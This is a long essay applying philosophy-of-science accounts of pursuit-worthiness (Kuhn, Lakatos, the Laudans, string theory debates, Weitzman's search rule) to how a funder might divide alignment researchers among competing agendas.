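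Šešelja and Straßer think that a theory that starts out promising must meet a rising standard to stay promising. Its supporters should either solve the problems they had a plan for or find a plan for the others. Continental drift met this standard for a while. Arthur Holmes proposed that radioactivity drives convection currents in the Earth's mantle and that these move the continents. This linked drift to the theory of radioactivity, a link that rival theories lacked. Alexander du Toit found further similarities between the coasts of South Africa and South America. But in the 1940s hardly anyone worked on drift, and it made no significant progress. Šešelja says that people assessing a theory should allow for the number of researchers and their funding before they count slow growth against it.

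Geologists later accepted that continents move, and doctors accepted that bacteria can cause ulcers, so these two cases cannot show how often theories with this profile succeed. The criteria do exclude some ideas. Immanuel Velikovsky held that Venus passed near the Earth some 5,000 years ago, and he used this to explain events such as the parting of the Red Sea. Šešelja and Straßer dismiss the idea because the events it was meant to explain were myths and because Velikovsky had no sound method for developing it. They would not dismiss it merely because it contradicts Newton's laws.

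Fischer sees a tension between two of the criteria, because the more tightly a theory's core hypotheses depend on each other, the less room researchers have to change one that runs into trouble. He also gives an example from particle physics that shows the risk of relying on coherence. According to the naturalness principle, a fundamental theory should not need very finely tuned numbers. Supersymmetry, a proposed extension of the accepted theory of particles, might remove the need for such tuning, and its supporters took its fit with the principle as a further reason to work on it. But the principle has shaky foundations, and experiments have persistently failed to confirm supersymmetry. Two ideas can support each other and both be wrong, and this danger is probably greater in a field where most people work on one agenda, because they are likely to develop their assumptions together.

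Šešelja and Straßer's criterion of programmatic character is the most useful of these for alignment because, unlike Laudan's measure, it takes the field's main unsolved problem into account. An agenda is less promising if its researchers cannot explain how they could get from today's models to systems more capable than their overseers. The standard for such an explanation is modest, since Wegener's model only had to fit what geologists knew and give them something to study. An agenda could meet this standard and still fail, so meeting it is a reason to fund the work but hardly a reason to rely on the results.

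### Reasons that are not evidence

Fleisher, who defended Marshall and Warren's work on ulcers, calls a reason inquisitive if it concerns promoting successful inquiry, whether or not it is evidence. Testability is one such reason. A good analogy is another, because it suggests tests that are worth running even if the theory fails them. Fischer says that programmatic character is also an inquisitive reason. On this account, having a plan for the next experiment can be the right kind of reason to pursue a theory in a science that aims at knowledge, even though the plan does not make the theory more likely to be true.

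Some things that help a scientist learn are not good reasons to choose a theory. Fleisher imagines Sammy, a scientist who works better when she eats sandwiches and who can join either of two laboratories that study equally viable theories. One laboratory is nearer to a sandwich shop, so she would probably learn more there, but Fleisher denies that this is an inquisitive reason to work on that laboratory's theory. He thinks the reason is too weak to be worth weighing. If Sammy weighed every reason this weak, she would never reach a decision, and if she weighed only this one, she would give it too much importance.

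Fischer replies that this makes the difference a matter of degree. If one laboratory had no food at all, that might be a weighty enough reason to count. He therefore separates the promise of a theory from the promise of the setting where people work on it, because closing the shop would not make the theory any less interesting.

The same distinction applies when some alignment agendas have far more staff and computing power than others. A researcher may have good reason to join the agenda with the best-equipped laboratory, but the equipment does not make the idea itself more promising. A funder who could buy the same equipment for a rival agenda should not count it in the first one's favour.

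### Gains minus costs

None of these accounts includes what the work would cost. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who also did government-funded work in geoscience, had treated research as an economic problem. Hypotheses come in a flood, he wrote, and checking each of them is "so very costly in time, energy, and money". Scientists therefore have to choose the ones that promise the best return. Fischer gives the idea a modern form:

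promise = expected epistemic gain − cost

Rune Nyrup, a philosopher of science, applied the idea of expected epistemic gain to hypotheses. Epistemic gain is anything that adds to or improves knowledge. The expected gain from working on a hypothesis is the sum of the gains from each possible outcome, weighted by their probabilities. Scientists may accept the hypothesis, reject it or withhold judgement, and they may learn something in each case.

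In an example with invented numbers, agenda A has a 60% chance of working. Success would be worth 30 points, failure would be too ambiguous to teach anyone anything, and 10 points are subtracted for the work involved. Agenda B has a 20% chance of working. Success would be worth 50 points, failure would be clear enough to be worth 10, and 6 points are subtracted for the work.

A: (0.6 × 30) + (0.4 × 0) − 10 = 8

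B: (0.2 × 50) + (0.8 × 10) − 6 = 12

B is more promising, although A is three times as likely to work. So evidence that an approach is correct affects its promise only by changing the probabilities. B's lead also depends on what researchers would learn if it failed. If they would learn nothing, B's score falls to 4, which is lower than A's.

Nobody has real numbers of this kind. Fischer notes that one would have to measure knowledge and cost in the same unit, list every possible outcome and give each a probability, which is especially doubtful in basic research. Two other philosophers, Vijay and Arrabito, object that the formula misses gains that belong to no particular outcome. A genome database, for example, may prove useful years later in ways nobody foresaw. Jamie Shaw doubts that scientists can rank projects by promise at all when no practical need sets a deadline.

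Some comparisons are possible without numbers. If two projects have the same expected gain, the cheaper one is more promising, and if they cost the same, the one with the higher expected gain is. In the example, both agendas have an expected gain of 18, so a funder could choose B knowing only that the gains were equal and that B was cheaper. The comparison is harder when one project has a higher expected gain but also costs more. The formula also scores a project only at a given size, so a funder deciding how many people to put on A would have to estimate the gain and cost of each addition.

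The formula helps explain why some other signs of promise matter. Nyrup argues that an analogy reduces the effort research takes because scientists can apply a way of modelling they already understand to a new subject. Rutherford, for example, could draw on an existing way of modelling small bodies circling a large one.

Duerr and Fischer treat the formula as a framework whose users have to say what the gains and costs are, who judges them, and how to weigh them. Their own answers rely on theoretical virtues, the qualities that scientists value in a theory, such as accuracy, explanatory power, consistency, simplicity and fertility. They take the gains from pursuing an idea to be the virtues it can reasonably be expected to have once scientists have developed it. They also count by-products as gains, such as a better method of calculation, which scientists may keep even if the idea fails.

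The costs are the mental effort of pursuing the idea and what researchers give up by neglecting other ideas. The idea's other virtues indicate how much effort it will take. A simple theory takes less effort to work with, one that fits established science lets researchers borrow results, and one with a clear research plan saves them from improvising at every step.

Duerr and Fischer imagine the judge as an ideal scientist who knows everything currently known, cares only about the aims of science, and reasons perfectly. Real judges deserve trust to the extent that they come close to this ideal. To weight the virtues, a judge should start with a rough ranking, check it against scientific achievements she admires and her general views about science, and adjust all three until they fit together. Two careful judges can still disagree. Einstein and Bohr agreed that quantum mechanics made accurate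 predictions, but Einstein thought it lacked internal coherence and was inconsistent with the rest of physics.

Duerr and Fischer conjecture that such disagreements will be limited because most judges would admire much the same achievements, such as relativity or the modern synthesis in evolutionary biology. This is less likely to hold in alignment, which has no shared achievement of that standing. Two alignment researchers could each settle on a careful ranking of the virtues and have no common example to test their rankings against.

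### A lower bar or a different test

Some philosophers describe the criteria for pursuit as weaker versions of the criteria for acceptance. Fischer finds this tendency in the work of Peter Achinstein, and Duerr and Fischer see a hint of it in Laudan's later writing. The description has some merit. Scientists choosing what to work on often have no evidence yet, and they rely on analogies, resemblances and rules of thumb that would be poor grounds for believing the result.

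Duerr and Fischer answer that pursuing a theory requires less evidence than accepting it, but places greater demands on the theory in other ways. Many philosophers doubt that simplicity is a reason to accept a theory, since a simple theory may well be false. Simplicity is much less controversial as a reason to work on a theory, because a simple theory is easier to develop. The case for pursuing a theory may also rest on virtues it will have only if the work goes well, while the case for accepting it rests on virtues it already has.

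Šešelja and Straßer's view falls between the two. They judge whether to accept a theory by how coherent it is, and whether to pursue it by how coherent it might become. But they had to add programmatic character, which has no counterpart in BonJour's theory.

The better view is that the criteria for pursuing an idea differ in kind from the criteria for accepting it, as Hilbert's result on invariants shows. If the criteria for pursuit were only weaker, every result that met the criteria for acceptance would meet them too. Hilbert's result was beyond doubt, yet it left little to work on. Evidence still matters for pursuit, since an idea that is almost certain to fail usually has a low expected gain. But the adviser who wants to move 90 researchers to one agenda cannot just say that pursuit requires less evidence. The adviser would have to argue that the agenda has enough left for 90 people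 to learn, and that learning it is worth the resources it would take.

### Norms for criticising a pursuit

Marina DiMarco and Kareem Khalifa ask when one may fairly criticise scientists for what they work on, rather than looking for signs of promise. According to Fischer, they propose two kinds of norm, which they call apocritic, from a Greek word for answering. Under an obligation, some scientists with the right capability should pursue a question if it has a certain feature. For example, if a pandemic threatens, one may criticise scientists who could look for a vaccine for not trying. Under a prohibition, no scientist should pursue a question that has a certain defect. For example, one may criticise an experiment that makes animals suffer needlessly.

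An obligation to pursue an idea applies only to some capable scientists, so a successful argument that the field ought to work on agenda A would not show that most of the field should. A prohibition applies to everyone. In alignment, one defect that might justify a prohibition is the one Jha and colleagues describe, where work makes models more competent without making their aims safer.

A more important norm can override either kind, and Fischer asks what determines when it should. For instance, scientists might be able to develop the vaccine only by harming animals. He also doubts that the norms can be specific enough. A biologist could not work out which theory to pursue from a general duty to help in a pandemic, and very detailed duties would probably conflict.

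Duerr and Fischer add that most projects have some defects and compete with others that have defects too, so a project's benefits have to be weighed against its defects, which the formula already does. They also treat capability as a matter of cost: if nobody can yet answer a question, its promise depends on how much it would cost to learn how. An advantage of DiMarco and Khalifa's norms is that a funder can use them without ranking proposals. She can reject a proposal for a serious defect without knowing how it compares with all the others.

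### Whether anyone can run a good experiment

Most of this literature is about theories. Fischer argues that a theory's promise depends partly on whether scientists can carry out good experiments on it, and that philosophers have neglected this. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, leaves out gravity, so physicists expect it to break down at extremely high energies. Reaching those energies with current technology would require a collider about ten million kilometres in size. For decades, however, the naturalness principle gave many physicists reason to think that the model would break down at much lower energies, near those at which they found the Higgs boson in 2012. Theories of new particles looked worth pursuing partly because physicists expected to be able to test them. When no new particles appeared, physicists became much more pessimistic about finding any.

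It makes sense to ask whether an experiment is worth doing only if it is feasible. Fischer then applies the formula to experiments and lists features that indicate gains and costs. The gains are greater if the experiment's signal stands out from the background, its results are precise, scientists need few doubtful assumptions to interpret them, and it can respond to a wide range of conditions. The costs are lower if the experiment is simple and fast and uses equipment and skills that scientists already have. These features can conflict. For example, the muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, measured one constant with unprecedented precision but can't do anything else.

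In Fischer's version of the formula, the probability of an outcome combines how likely the effect is to exist with how likely the experiment is to detect it. Suppose researchers want to know whether a training method leaves a model with hidden aims. If their test would miss well-hidden aims, they learn little when a model passes. For much more capable systems, researchers have only the stand-ins that Bowkis and colleagues describe. An agenda may therefore have a good theory and still not be very promising until someone devises a better test, and a funder might do more good by paying for that test.

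Physicists had a similar problem in the 1970s, when Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves and said that those who could not repeat his result had done the experiment wrongly. Physicists could not tell whether a detector worked without knowing whether the waves were there, and they could not know that without a working detector. The philosopher Allan Franklin argued that scientists can first calibrate an instrument on something they already understand. Alignment researchers can similarly train a known flaw into a model and see whether their test finds it. If it does, that shows only that the test detects flaws like the ones they put in.

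Researchers can also look for experiments that will teach them something whatever the result. Before physicists found the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, they had strong theoretical grounds for expecting to find something else new there if the particle did not exist. Alignment researchers rarely have a theory strong enough to guarantee an informative result, but they can still ask, before starting an experiment, what they would do differently after each possible result.

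Other kinds of uncertainty are harder to deal with. Scientists may not know which results are possible. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were calibrating a radio antenna in 1965 when they picked up unexplained noise, which turned out to be radiation left over from the early universe. Fischer thinks that experiments that respond to many conditions make such surprises more likely. Scientists may also misjudge how much a result will be worth. The discovery of the Higgs boson confirmed the Standard Model but disappointed physicists who had hoped for signs of something beyond the model. Szymon Miłkoś, another philosopher, suggests that scientists should put on record what they privately consider worth pursuing, so that others can assess it.

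The advantage of using existing equipment and skills complicates a funder's decision about whether to concentrate. The engineer Stephen Myers compares two colliders that competed from 1989. The Stanford Linear Collider was the first of its type and took a long time to perform well. Its rival at CERN, the European physics laboratory, used a tested design and soon outperformed it. Myers concludes that the leap to a new type of machine was too big. If building on existing work generally has this advantage, the alignment agenda that already has the most people and tools will often look cheapest to extend. Some of its apparent promise will then come from earlier investment in it, as can also happen with Laudan's rate of progress.

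Fischer thinks these features can help scientists choose between experiments on the same question. He accepts that there may be no meaningful way to compare experiments on very different questions that compete for the same money. A funder choosing between an agenda for task reliability and one for takeover avoidance may be in that position.

### The accounts compared

| Account | What it measures | Does it need a track record? | Can it rank two agendas? |
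|---|---|---|---|
| McMullin's untested fertility | How likely a theory is to lead to new results | No | Only by an expert's unaided judgement |
| Whitt's indices | Past growth; present analogies and experimental strategies | For the historical indices only | Only if one agenda is at least as good on every index |
| Šešelja and Straßer's potential coherence | Explanatory strengths, links, consistency and a plan for the known problems | Not at first, but later the theory must have grown | Partly, since the criteria have no fixed weights |
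| Fleisher's inquisitive reasons | Whether a reason promotes successful inquiry | No | No |
| Peirce and Nyrup's economic approach | Expected gain minus cost | No, though a record helps with the estimates | Yes, if someone can estimate and compare gains and costs |
| Duerr and Fischer's virtues | The theoretical virtues that an idea is likely to have, and the effort of pursuing it | No | Yes, by judgement, and careful judges may disagree |
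| DiMarco and Khalifa's norms | Whether scientists ought to pursue or avoid a question | No | No |
| Fischer's experimental promise | What feasible experiments would teach and cost | No, though existing equipment and skills lower the cost | Yes, if both agendas address the same question |

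## Whether a field may unite behind an unproven approach

A funder who has ranked agenda A first still has to decide how many of her 100 researchers should work on it. Scientists in many established fields have united behind one framework, and philosophers disagree about what those scientists had to know first. Thomas Kuhn thought the first converts to a new framework had little to go on except its promise. Rachel and Larry Laudan thought a whole field agrees on a theory only when it satisfies even the field's most demanding members.

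### Kuhn on promise and commitment

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists choosing between an old paradigm and a new one are deciding which should guide future research, often on problems that neither has fully solved. Their decision, he wrote, "must be based less on past achievement than on future promise". An early convert knows only that the old paradigm has failed to solve a few problems, and needs faith that the new one will solve many large ones. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Kuhn and the Question of Pursuit Worthiness*, point out that this decision is about what to pursue, although Kuhn calls it theory choice.

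Kuhn also thought that scientists gain a great deal by committing to a shared paradigm. He called their work under it "normal science." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, scientists doing normal science use the paradigm to solve further problems, without questioning it or seriously testing it. They can then work on details that few people would bother with while the basics were in dispute. They also run into anomalies, and if these persist or pile up, the scientists start to debate the paradigm's principles again. So on Kuhn's account, a united field can still discover that it was wrong.

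This strongly supports the adviser's case for moving 90 researchers to A. Alignment has no paradigm, and its researchers still argue about what the problem is. If 90 of them shared concepts and methods, they could do detailed work that small groups can't, and they might find A's faults sooner.

But Kuhn thought that only a few scientists take up a new paradigm on faith at first, sometimes for personal or aesthetic reasons, and that people who convert for such reasons alone often turn out to be wrong. If the paradigm is to succeed, its first supporters have to develop it until they can offer hard-headed arguments, which then persuade most of their colleagues. A funder who moved 90 researchers to A at the outset would skip the stage in which a few people produce those arguments.

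Kuhn also thought that science needs disagreement. He listed five qualities that scientists look for in a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He called them values because reasonable people can interpret and weigh them differently. If scientists all followed one exact rule instead, they would all make the same choice at the same time. Depending on how strict the rule was, they would either leave each theory for a more attractive one before anyone could improve it, or never try a new theory for long enough to show what it could do. Kuhn doubted that science would survive under such a rule. A funder who assigns 90 people by a single ranking imposes this kind of rule on the field, however carefully she made the ranking.

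Committing to one approach may require less belief in it than Kuhn supposed. The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom reads him as holding that scientists would not tackle very specialised problems without a rigid belief in the paradigm. Rowbottom objects that some will do it for a salary and a reputation. Šešelja and Straßer add that a scientist may simply judge the theory promising. Edward Frankland, for example, used atomic theory in his chemistry for years although he could not accept it as true. If they are right, alignment researchers could get the benefits of shared work on A without believing in it, and they would probably find it easier to leave A if it failed.

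### Laudan and Laudan on dominance

*Dominance and the Disunity of Method* (Laudan and Laudan, 1989) proposes that scientists in one field judge theories by different standards, and that the field reaches agreement when one theory is dominant, meaning that it comes out best on every standard in use. The proposal is meant to explain both agreement and disagreement. Most people suppose that scientists in a field share standards, because their agreement is otherwise hard to explain. But shared standards make it hard to explain why they disagree, or why anyone takes up a new theory early.

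Suppose that some geologists accept a theory if it explains the known facts, while others also require it to have correctly predicted something new. The first group will take up a new theory early and develop it, and the second will join them only if its predictions succeed. Everyone then agrees, although nobody has changed standards. According to a review essay, *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, the Laudans ranked standards by strictness, with successful new predictions as the strictest. Under that ranking, a theory that satisfied the strictest scientists would satisfy everyone else too.

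Their example is the revival of continental drift. In the 1950s the geophysicist S. K. Runcorn and his group measured the magnetism of old rocks, which preserves the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when the rocks formed. They wanted to show that the pole had moved and the continents had not. But the polar path they calculated from European rocks differed consistently from the one they calculated from North American rocks. The difference disappeared if the two continents had once formed a single landmass, and Runcorn came to accept drift. Most geologists knew little about rock magnetism, and his results did not persuade them.

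In 1960 Harry Hess proposed that new sea floor forms at ridges in the middle of the oceans and spreads outwards, carrying the continents with it. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews argued in 1963 that if Hess was right, the sea floor should have matching magnetic stripes on both sides of a ridge, because the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time. In April 1966, geologists at a meeting of the American Geophysical Union saw a remarkably symmetrical magnetic profile from the Pacific. In November, Lynn Sykes confirmed another prediction, about how the sea floor moves along the fractures between ridges. Until that winter most American geologists had believed that the continents stay where they are, but by the spring of 1967 most accepted that they move.

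On this account, the colleague who objects to moving 90 researchers has a point. The few people who find A promising can work on it now, but the field will agree on A only when it satisfies the sceptics. In alignment, A's researchers would come closest to matching the geologists' predictions by correctly predicting how their method will behave in a more capable model than any they have used. However, the Laudans explain when scientists agree, and a funder can move 90 people even if no one agrees with her.

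Kaiser (1993) replied in *Philosophers Adrift?* that the history of continental drift does not fit the Laudans' model and seems to weaken it. According to the review essay, his main reason is that geologists could disagree without having different standards, because what they saw in the evidence depended partly on the theories they already held. Wegener's supporters, for instance, took the matching coastlines as evidence of drift, while his opponents dismissed the match as an accident. The magnetic measurements of the 1960s were precise enough to leave much less room for such conflicting interpretations. If Kaiser is right, a better test might do more to unite alignment researchers than further work on any one agenda.

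### Lakatos on progressive and degenerating programmes

The PhilPapers entry *Imre Lakatos* explains that the philosopher tried to combine Kuhn's account with Karl Popper's view that scientists should try to refute their theories. Lakatos thought scientists work in research programmes. Each programme has a hard core of laws that its members will not give up, and a protective belt of further assumptions that they may change when a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if these changes lead to new predictions and at least some come true. Otherwise it is degenerating.

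Cabrera, in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to show why new predictions might matter so much:

P(theory given evidence) = P(theory) × P(evidence given theory) ÷ P(evidence)

Suppose a theory has a 10% chance of being true and implies that a certain result will appear. If the result has only a 5% chance of appearing if the theory is false, seeing it raises the theory's probability to about 69%. If that chance is 90%, seeing the result raises the theory's probability only to about 11%.

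Lakatos's position falls between Kuhn's and the Laudans'. Researchers may commit themselves to a hard core without proof, but they have to keep justifying the commitment by correctly predicting surprising results, the kind of success that the Laudans' strictest scientists demand. A funder could apply this test by sending many people to A because of its promise and keeping them there as long as such predictions kept coming true. More researchers will make more predictions, but it is less obvious that a larger share of their predictions will come true. So this test should favour the best-staffed agenda less than Larry Laudan's rate of progress does.

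The rule includes no stopping point. Lakatos wanted critics to treat young programmes leniently, and held that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme "until it is overtaken by a rival and even after". The funder would have to set her own limit. She would also need someone working on a rival, since otherwise nothing could overtake A.

### One revolution, several accounts

These philosophers all appealed to history, but accounts of the geological case differ. Henry Frankel, following Lakatos, described it as a contest between three research programmes that drift won through its prediction about the magnetic stripes. He had to amend Lakatos's theory, because he counted the explanation of what moves the continents as part of drift's hard core, and drift's supporters kept changing that explanation. Ursula Marvin, a geologist, thought the history bore out Kuhn. She described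 a "bandwagon effect" and suggested that geologists had to some extent ignored the cases that plate tectonics explained badly. J. Tuzo Wilson, who had predicted the movement that Sykes confirmed, also cited Kuhn, but thought the revolution was mainly a change of ideas rather than better data. Dan McKenzie, who helped to introduce the idea of plates, thought geologists had been right to wait for clear evidence from the ocean floor.

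Kuhn made a general objection of this kind to Lakatos, who preferred whichever theory of method made more of the history of science look rational. According to Rational Realm, a website with notes on the philosophy of science, Kuhn called this test circular because everyone who writes history interprets it from some standpoint. *The Laws of Scientific Change*, a chapter of an open textbook, adds that historians and philosophers disagree about whether theory change follows general patterns.

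Plate tectonics is therefore a poor basis for concluding that a field must wait for its strictest members. Still, it is fairly secure in all these accounts that a small minority worked on drift for decades, and that most of the field accepted the theory within about a year of the 1966 results. Rachel Laudan adds that geologists still did not know what force moves the plates. So they accepted the theory on strong evidence while leaving a major question open.

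### Copernicus and Ptolemy

Kuhn thought sixteenth-century astronomers chose differently between Ptolemy's system and Copernicus's because they applied shared values in different ways. An astronomer who valued simplicity might admire Copernicus for explaining the backward drift of the planets without epicycles, the small circles Ptolemy had added to the planets' paths. Another might notice that Copernicus still needed epicycles to match the observations. Consistency with the physics of the time clearly favoured Ptolemy.

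Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, thinks that astronomers agreed more about the merits of Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems than Kuhn suggests. Many of them liked Copernicus's methods for avoiding the equant, a device by which Ptolemy made a planet move evenly around a point that was not the centre of its circle. But Tycho Brahe and a group of astronomers at Wittenberg tried to use those methods in systems that kept the Earth at the centre. Many astronomers also agreed that Copernicus's system had a problem because it contradicted Aristotle's physics. Some responded by keeping the Earth still, while others, including Galileo, thought the problem was worth solving and worked on a physics in which the Earth could move.

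On Lichtenstein's reading, these astronomers disagreed mainly about promise. They differed over whether Copernicus's improvements required a moving Earth and whether further work could remove his system's faults. To the objection that some of them simply believed the Earth stands still, he grants that such beliefs influence what people find promising, but insists that judging a claim differs from judging where to work. The distinction is sound, but it makes his reading hard to test, because an astronomer who believed the Earth stood still might have done the same work as one who merely found the idea of a moving Earth unpromising.

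If he is right, a funder can learn little about where to put people by asking which agenda has the best results. Two alignment researchers may agree about what approach A has achieved and about its worst weakness, but disagree about whether anyone can fix that weakness without abandoning A. Astronomers who disagreed in this way divided the work, and some developed the physics that Copernicus's system needed. Nobody can know whether a united field would have developed that physics faster.

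### String theory and the argument from no alternatives

Physicists concentrated on string theory without direct evidence for it. The theory describes particles as different vibrations of tiny strings. It might unite gravity with the other three known forces, which the Standard Model does not. But a direct test would take energies far beyond those of any existing accelerator. The theory also appears to have around 10^500 solutions, and nobody knows which, if any, describes our universe. Even so, string theorists formed one of the largest communities in theoretical physics and for many years wrote most of the top-cited papers in their field.

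The physicist Lee Smolin blamed groupthink and career pressure for string theory's dominance. Richard Dawid, a physicist turned philosopher, thought that string theorists had quietly adopted new ways of assessing theories, and in 2013 he defended three of them. One is to count the success of similar theories in high-energy physics as support. Another is to count the connections a theory reveals between facts that seemed unrelated, as when string theory unexpectedly implied a particle that carries gravity. The most important for the funder's decision is the no-alternatives argument, which holds that a theory gains support when scientists can find no other way to do what it does.

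The argument depends on how many possible theories there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that physicists have one theory that fits everything they know. There is a 50% chance that no other theory would fit, and a 50% chance that nine others would, though nobody has thought of them. Exactly one of the theories that fit is correct, and each is equally likely to be. The known theory then has a 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.1) = 55% chance of being correct. Now suppose that physicists search for other theories, and that the search would have an 80% chance of finding one if the nine existed. They find none. The chance that the known theory has no rivals rises from 50% to about 83%, and the chance that it is correct rises from 55% to 85%.

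So a failure to find alternatives can be evidence, and Dawid and his colleagues proved that this holds more generally under certain assumptions. But its strength depends on how hard people have looked. If so few people had searched that they had only a 10% chance of finding one of the nine, finding nothing would raise the known theory's probability only from 55% to about 57%. A funder who moves 90 of 100 researchers to A will probably hear of few new rivals to A, but that will be very weak evidence that A is correct.

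The example also assumes that one of the theories must be correct. This is reasonable in physics, if there is some true account of the forces. But nothing guarantees that any alignment approach works. If there were a 50% chance that none does, the 85% would fall to about 43%.

Cabrera argues that the debate about string theory became so heated because both sides confused whether to believe the theory with whether to work on it. When Dawid writes that physicists trust the theory or find it viable, he could mean either. If he means that they believe it, most string theorists would deny it. If he means that they think it worth working on, he has not described a revolution, since philosophers never agreed on a standard for when a theory is worth pursuing. Cabrera finds the same confusion among critics. Peter Woit, for example, was surprised that prominent theorists chose to believe the theory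 rather than give it up for its lack of predictions, but a theorist can refuse to give up a theory without believing it.

Cabrera thinks the lack of alternatives is a weak reason to believe string theory but a good reason to pursue it. If only one approach might explain something, and there is no strong reason to think an explanation is impossible, it makes sense to keep working on it. The work may remove the approach's faults or lead to a different solution. Dawid, however, said at a conference in Munich in 2015 that his arguments were reasons to believe the theory, not merely to pursue it. The invented example suggests that he is partly right, since a thorough search that finds no alternatives does raise the probability that the existing approach is correct. Cabrera agrees, but doubts that the increase is usually enough for knowledge.

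However, showing that string theory is worth pursuing doesn't answer Smolin, who already thought it was. He objected that it received too much of the field's attention and that physicists should do more to develop other approaches. Dawid does not count one of these, loop quantum gravity, as an alternative because it tries to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics but not to unify all the forces. Cabrera agrees, but adds that if two approaches are about equally well supported, both can be worth pursuing. This permits work on string theory but doesn't determine how many people should do it.

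Dawid's reply also shows that the number of alternatives depends on how people state the goal. Physicists who want to unify all the forces have fewer options than those who only want a quantum theory of gravity. In alignment, a funder could make A look like the only option by describing the goal in terms that only A's researchers use. She should therefore choose one of the ideals that Jha and colleagues distinguish before she counts A's rivals.

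### Options nobody has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that scientists often fail to think of all the possibilities. They have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of, and later scientists have found a very different one that the earlier evidence would have supported equally well. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. If it applies to today's theories, being the best known option is weak evidence that a theory is correct. Dawid was cautious about his argument from unexpected connections for a similar reason, since a theory that nobody has thought of might make the same connections.

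Geologists in the 1920s were in roughly this position. They could choose among land bridges, a shrinking Earth and Wegener's drifting continents, but Hess would not propose sea-floor spreading for more than thirty years. A committee that had chosen the best of these in 1925 and stopped looking for others would have chosen a theory that geologists now reject.

The best of the known approaches may still be the one to work on, since nobody can work on an idea that doesn't exist yet. But its rank is no reason to stop looking for others, because the ranking covers only known approaches. A funder would need some further reason to stop, such as evidence that many capable people have looked hard and found nothing, or a deadline too close for a new idea to mature. Without either, the case for keeping some people on the search is strong.

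### What would justify uniting a field

Sceptics of an approach work on rivals and look for faults. A field loses much of that work when it unites, so one can argue that it should first have evidence good enough to satisfy the sceptics. This argument is about the field, not its individual members, so the case of Marshall and Warren does not refute it. But the standard is hard to meet, because nobody has such evidence for any alignment approach, and perhaps nobody will have it in time.

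A less demanding version would require only that the approach have a reasonable chance of being correct, say 10% or 20%. Cabrera rejects a threshold like this for pursuit. He argues that physicists had good reason to develop Niels Bohr's model of the atom, even though philosophers often describe it as internally inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory has no chance of being true as it stands. But he is asking whether anyone should work on a theory, and it could still be reasonable to want better odds before most of a field works on one.

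The best argument that promise is enough comes from Kuhn's account of detailed work. If an approach needs many people before anyone can test it properly, a field that waits for evidence before committing them will never get any. Whether this applies depends on the approach. Marshall and his colleagues needed only 100 patients for their first study, whereas physicists need an expensive collider to look for a new particle. So the adviser should have to explain what 90 researchers could find out about A that 30 could not. If the adviser can't, the argument from detailed work supports assigning only 30.

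One could also hold that promise justifies more work on an approach but does not justify taking people away from its rivals. Šešelja and Straßer support the first part of this view, since they hold that several theories can be worth pursuing at once, so calling one promising implies nothing bad about another. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, Wilson himself worked on three rival hypotheses, that the Earth is contracting, that it is expanding, and that convection currents move the continents. This let him compare their strengths and weaknesses as someone who had worked on each.

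The difficulty is that a funder with a fixed budget can't add people to A without taking them from other work. If her field grows from 100 researchers to 150, she can send all 50 newcomers to A and leave the rivals as they are. If it stays at 100, she can only decide how much to weaken the rivals. The view is still the most defensible one if it allows her to give A the largest share while keeping enough people to develop the rivals and look for new ideas. Promise alone can justify that much concentration. To go further, she needs either evidence that would satisfy A's critics or a good argument that A can't be tested with fewer people.

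A neglected idea can come back later, but it may need people who do not support it to revive it. Continental drift came back after a decade in which hardly anyone worked on it, partly because Runcorn's group, who were trying to show that the continents had not moved, measured rocks on both sides of the Atlantic. The field did not accept the idea until 1966.

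## Models of one funder choosing what to investigate first

A funder can put her researchers on one approach, see what they find, and then move them to another. The order matters because a good early result saves her the cost of trying the rest. Economists have worked out the best order for a simplified version of this problem, and it does not always start with the approach most likely to work.

### Weitzman's rule

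Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagined a research department that wants a cheaper way to make a product. It has two candidate technologies, can learn what each would save only by paying to develop it, and will use at most one. He turned this into a problem about Pandora, who has several closed boxes. She knows what each box costs to open and the probability of each possible prize inside. She opens boxes one at a time, stops when she likes, and keeps only the best prize she has found.

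Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, use a version of his example without interest or delays. Option A (no relation to the funder's agenda A) costs 15 to investigate and pays 100 or 55 with equal chance. Option B costs 20 and pays 240 with a 20% chance, but otherwise nothing. If the funder could investigate only one, their expected net values would be:

A: (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 55) − 15 = 62.5

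B: (0.2 × 240) − 20 = 28

A also costs less and never comes up empty. Weitzman expected most economists and engineers to guess that A should go first.

His rule gives each option a reservation value, z. Suppose the funder already has a sure payoff in hand. If it is small, investigating another option is worth the cost, and if it is large, it isn't. The reservation value is the sure payoff at which she would not care either way. At that point the cost of investigating equals the expected excess of the option's payoff over z, counting only payoffs above z:

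A: 15 = 0.5 × (100 − z), so z = 70

B: 20 = 0.2 × (240 − z), so z = 140

Weitzman proved that the best plan is always to investigate the remaining option with the highest z, and to stop once the best payoff so far exceeds every remaining z. So B goes first. If it pays 240, the funder stops, and if it pays nothing, she investigates A. The value of the whole search is:

B first: −20 + (0.2 × 240) + (0.8 × 62.5) = 78

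A first: −15 − 20 + (0.2 × 240) + (0.8 × 77.5) = 75

If she starts with A, she goes on to B whatever she finds, because even a payoff of 100 is below B's reservation value of 140. If she starts with B, she has a 20% chance of not having to pay for A. That saves her 3 on average, which is the whole difference between the two plans. In Weitzman's original version, with 10% interest and B taking twice as long as A, starting with B is still better, but only by an expected value of 56.3 to 55.9.

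An option's rank under the rule does not depend on how bad its worse outcomes are. If A's lower payoff were 0 instead of 55, its reservation value would still be 70. Options rank highly because of their high possible payoffs, and Weitzman concluded that "low-probability high-payoff situations should be prime candidates for early investigation".

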